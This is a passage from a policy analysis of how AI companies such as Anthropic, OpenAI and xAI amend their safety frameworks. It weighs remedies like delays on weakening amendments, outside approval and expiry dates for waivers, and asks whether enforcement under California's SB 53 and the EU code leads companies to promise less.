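A company could publish a draft amendment, invite comments for a few weeks and answer the main objections before adopting it. This would at least catch unclear wording. Readers of a draft could have spotted the ambiguous research threshold in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy before it took effect. But the company could still ignore objections to the substance, and some security measures could not safely be published for comment.

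Delaying changes would do more to stop a company from loosening a rule just before it applies. Kydland and Prescott suggested a two-year delay for economic policy, which would be far too long for frameworks that companies revise several times a year. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the EU code's drafters recommended something similar for the code itself, with updates at regular intervals, perhaps every two years, and immediate changes only in "very rare and exceptional cases".

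A delay of 30 or 60 days would be more realistic for company frameworks, and it would need to apply only to changes that weaken them. The table shows how such a delay would have affected three earlier decisions.

| Decision | Timing | With a 30-day delay | With a 60-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to define early-warning tests, March 2025 | 52 days before releasing Claude Opus 4 | New text in force at launch | Old promise in force at launch |
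| Anthropic narrows its security standard, May 2025 | 8 days before releasing Claude Opus 4 | Old standard in force at launch | Old standard in force at launch |
| OpenAI reads its misalignment rule narrowly, February 2026 | Disclosed in the model's system card | No effect, since the text did not change | No effect, since the text did not change |

With a mandatory delay on amendments, Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard for at least 22 days in May 2025, postpone the launch or openly make an exception. The OpenAI case shows the main weakness of a delay, which is that slower amendments give companies more reason to reinterpret a rule instead. A company could guard against this by promising to follow the stricter reading of an unclear rule until it amends the text.

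### Outside approval and expiry dates

Medical regulation offers a model for outside approval. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, describes how the US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers submit a plan in advance for changes they may make to an AI device after it goes on sale. Rost rates the system as strong on accountability, partly because the agency can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. An AI company might similarly get advance approval for routine changes, such as replacing an outdated test, and need separate permission to waive a safeguard.

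It is less clear who would give that permission. The outside assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI know the models well but have no power to block a decision. The EU's AI Office has legal authority but may lack the staff, and the code's drafters urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. An outside body could also become too lenient, as European finance ministers did with each other's deficits. Outside approval would probably be the most effective of these remedies, but it is the furthest from ready.

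Expiry dates would be much easier to introduce. A company could state that any waiver ends after 90 days and that the original safeguard returns automatically. Somebody other than the manager who asked for the waiver should decide whether to renew it, to avoid repeating NASA's mistake. The external auditors that six companies agreed to hire after the September 2026 accord could at least check that expired waivers had ended. A company could still amend the rule to make the exception permanent, but it would have to do so publicly.

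### Whether enforcement leads companies to promise less

The main argument against all these measures is that companies control what they promise. If breaking a promise can lead to a fine, or loosening one can lead to months of procedure, their lawyers will advise them to promise only what the law requires. The public would then get more reliable compliance with weaker commitments.

The most direct evidence comes from Microsoft, which gave "regulatory obligations" as its reason for discussing improvements to its framework less often. California and the EU both require a yearly review, so the legal minimum seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary promise, though that promise concerned a meeting rather than a safeguard.

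xAI's revision of June 2026 may be a more serious example. The general criteria that replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty are "systemic risk acceptance criteria", a phrase from the EU code. A court could easily tell whether a model had exceeded the old limit, but would find the new statement much harder to apply. xAI's reason for the change is unknown. OpenAI's two frameworks also differ in the way the argument predicts, because the one it wrote for regulators has no requirement to halt development.

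Anthropic removed its pause commitment eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite seven months before California enacted the law, and the company gave other reasons for the change. The removal is therefore weaker evidence of the law's influence than the timing suggests.

Zhu's data do not show a general retreat after the law took effect. Weakenings made up 78 percent of the changes to existing commitments in the six revisions before 2026 and 72 percent in the six after. Companies added 52 commitments in the earlier group and 121 in the later one (64 without Meta's unusually large revision). Some of these additions may be little more than descriptions the law requires. Two days before the law took effect, xAI published a revision that made its framework slightly stricter, strengthening three commitments, adding five and weakening one.

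Companies therefore seem to word some promises more cautiously when a regulator might enforce them, but there is little sign so far that they promise less overall. If they did, a legal minimum could limit the damage. The EU's state-of-the-art requirement sets such a minimum, whereas California specifies the subjects a framework must cover and lets the company decide how much to promise on each.
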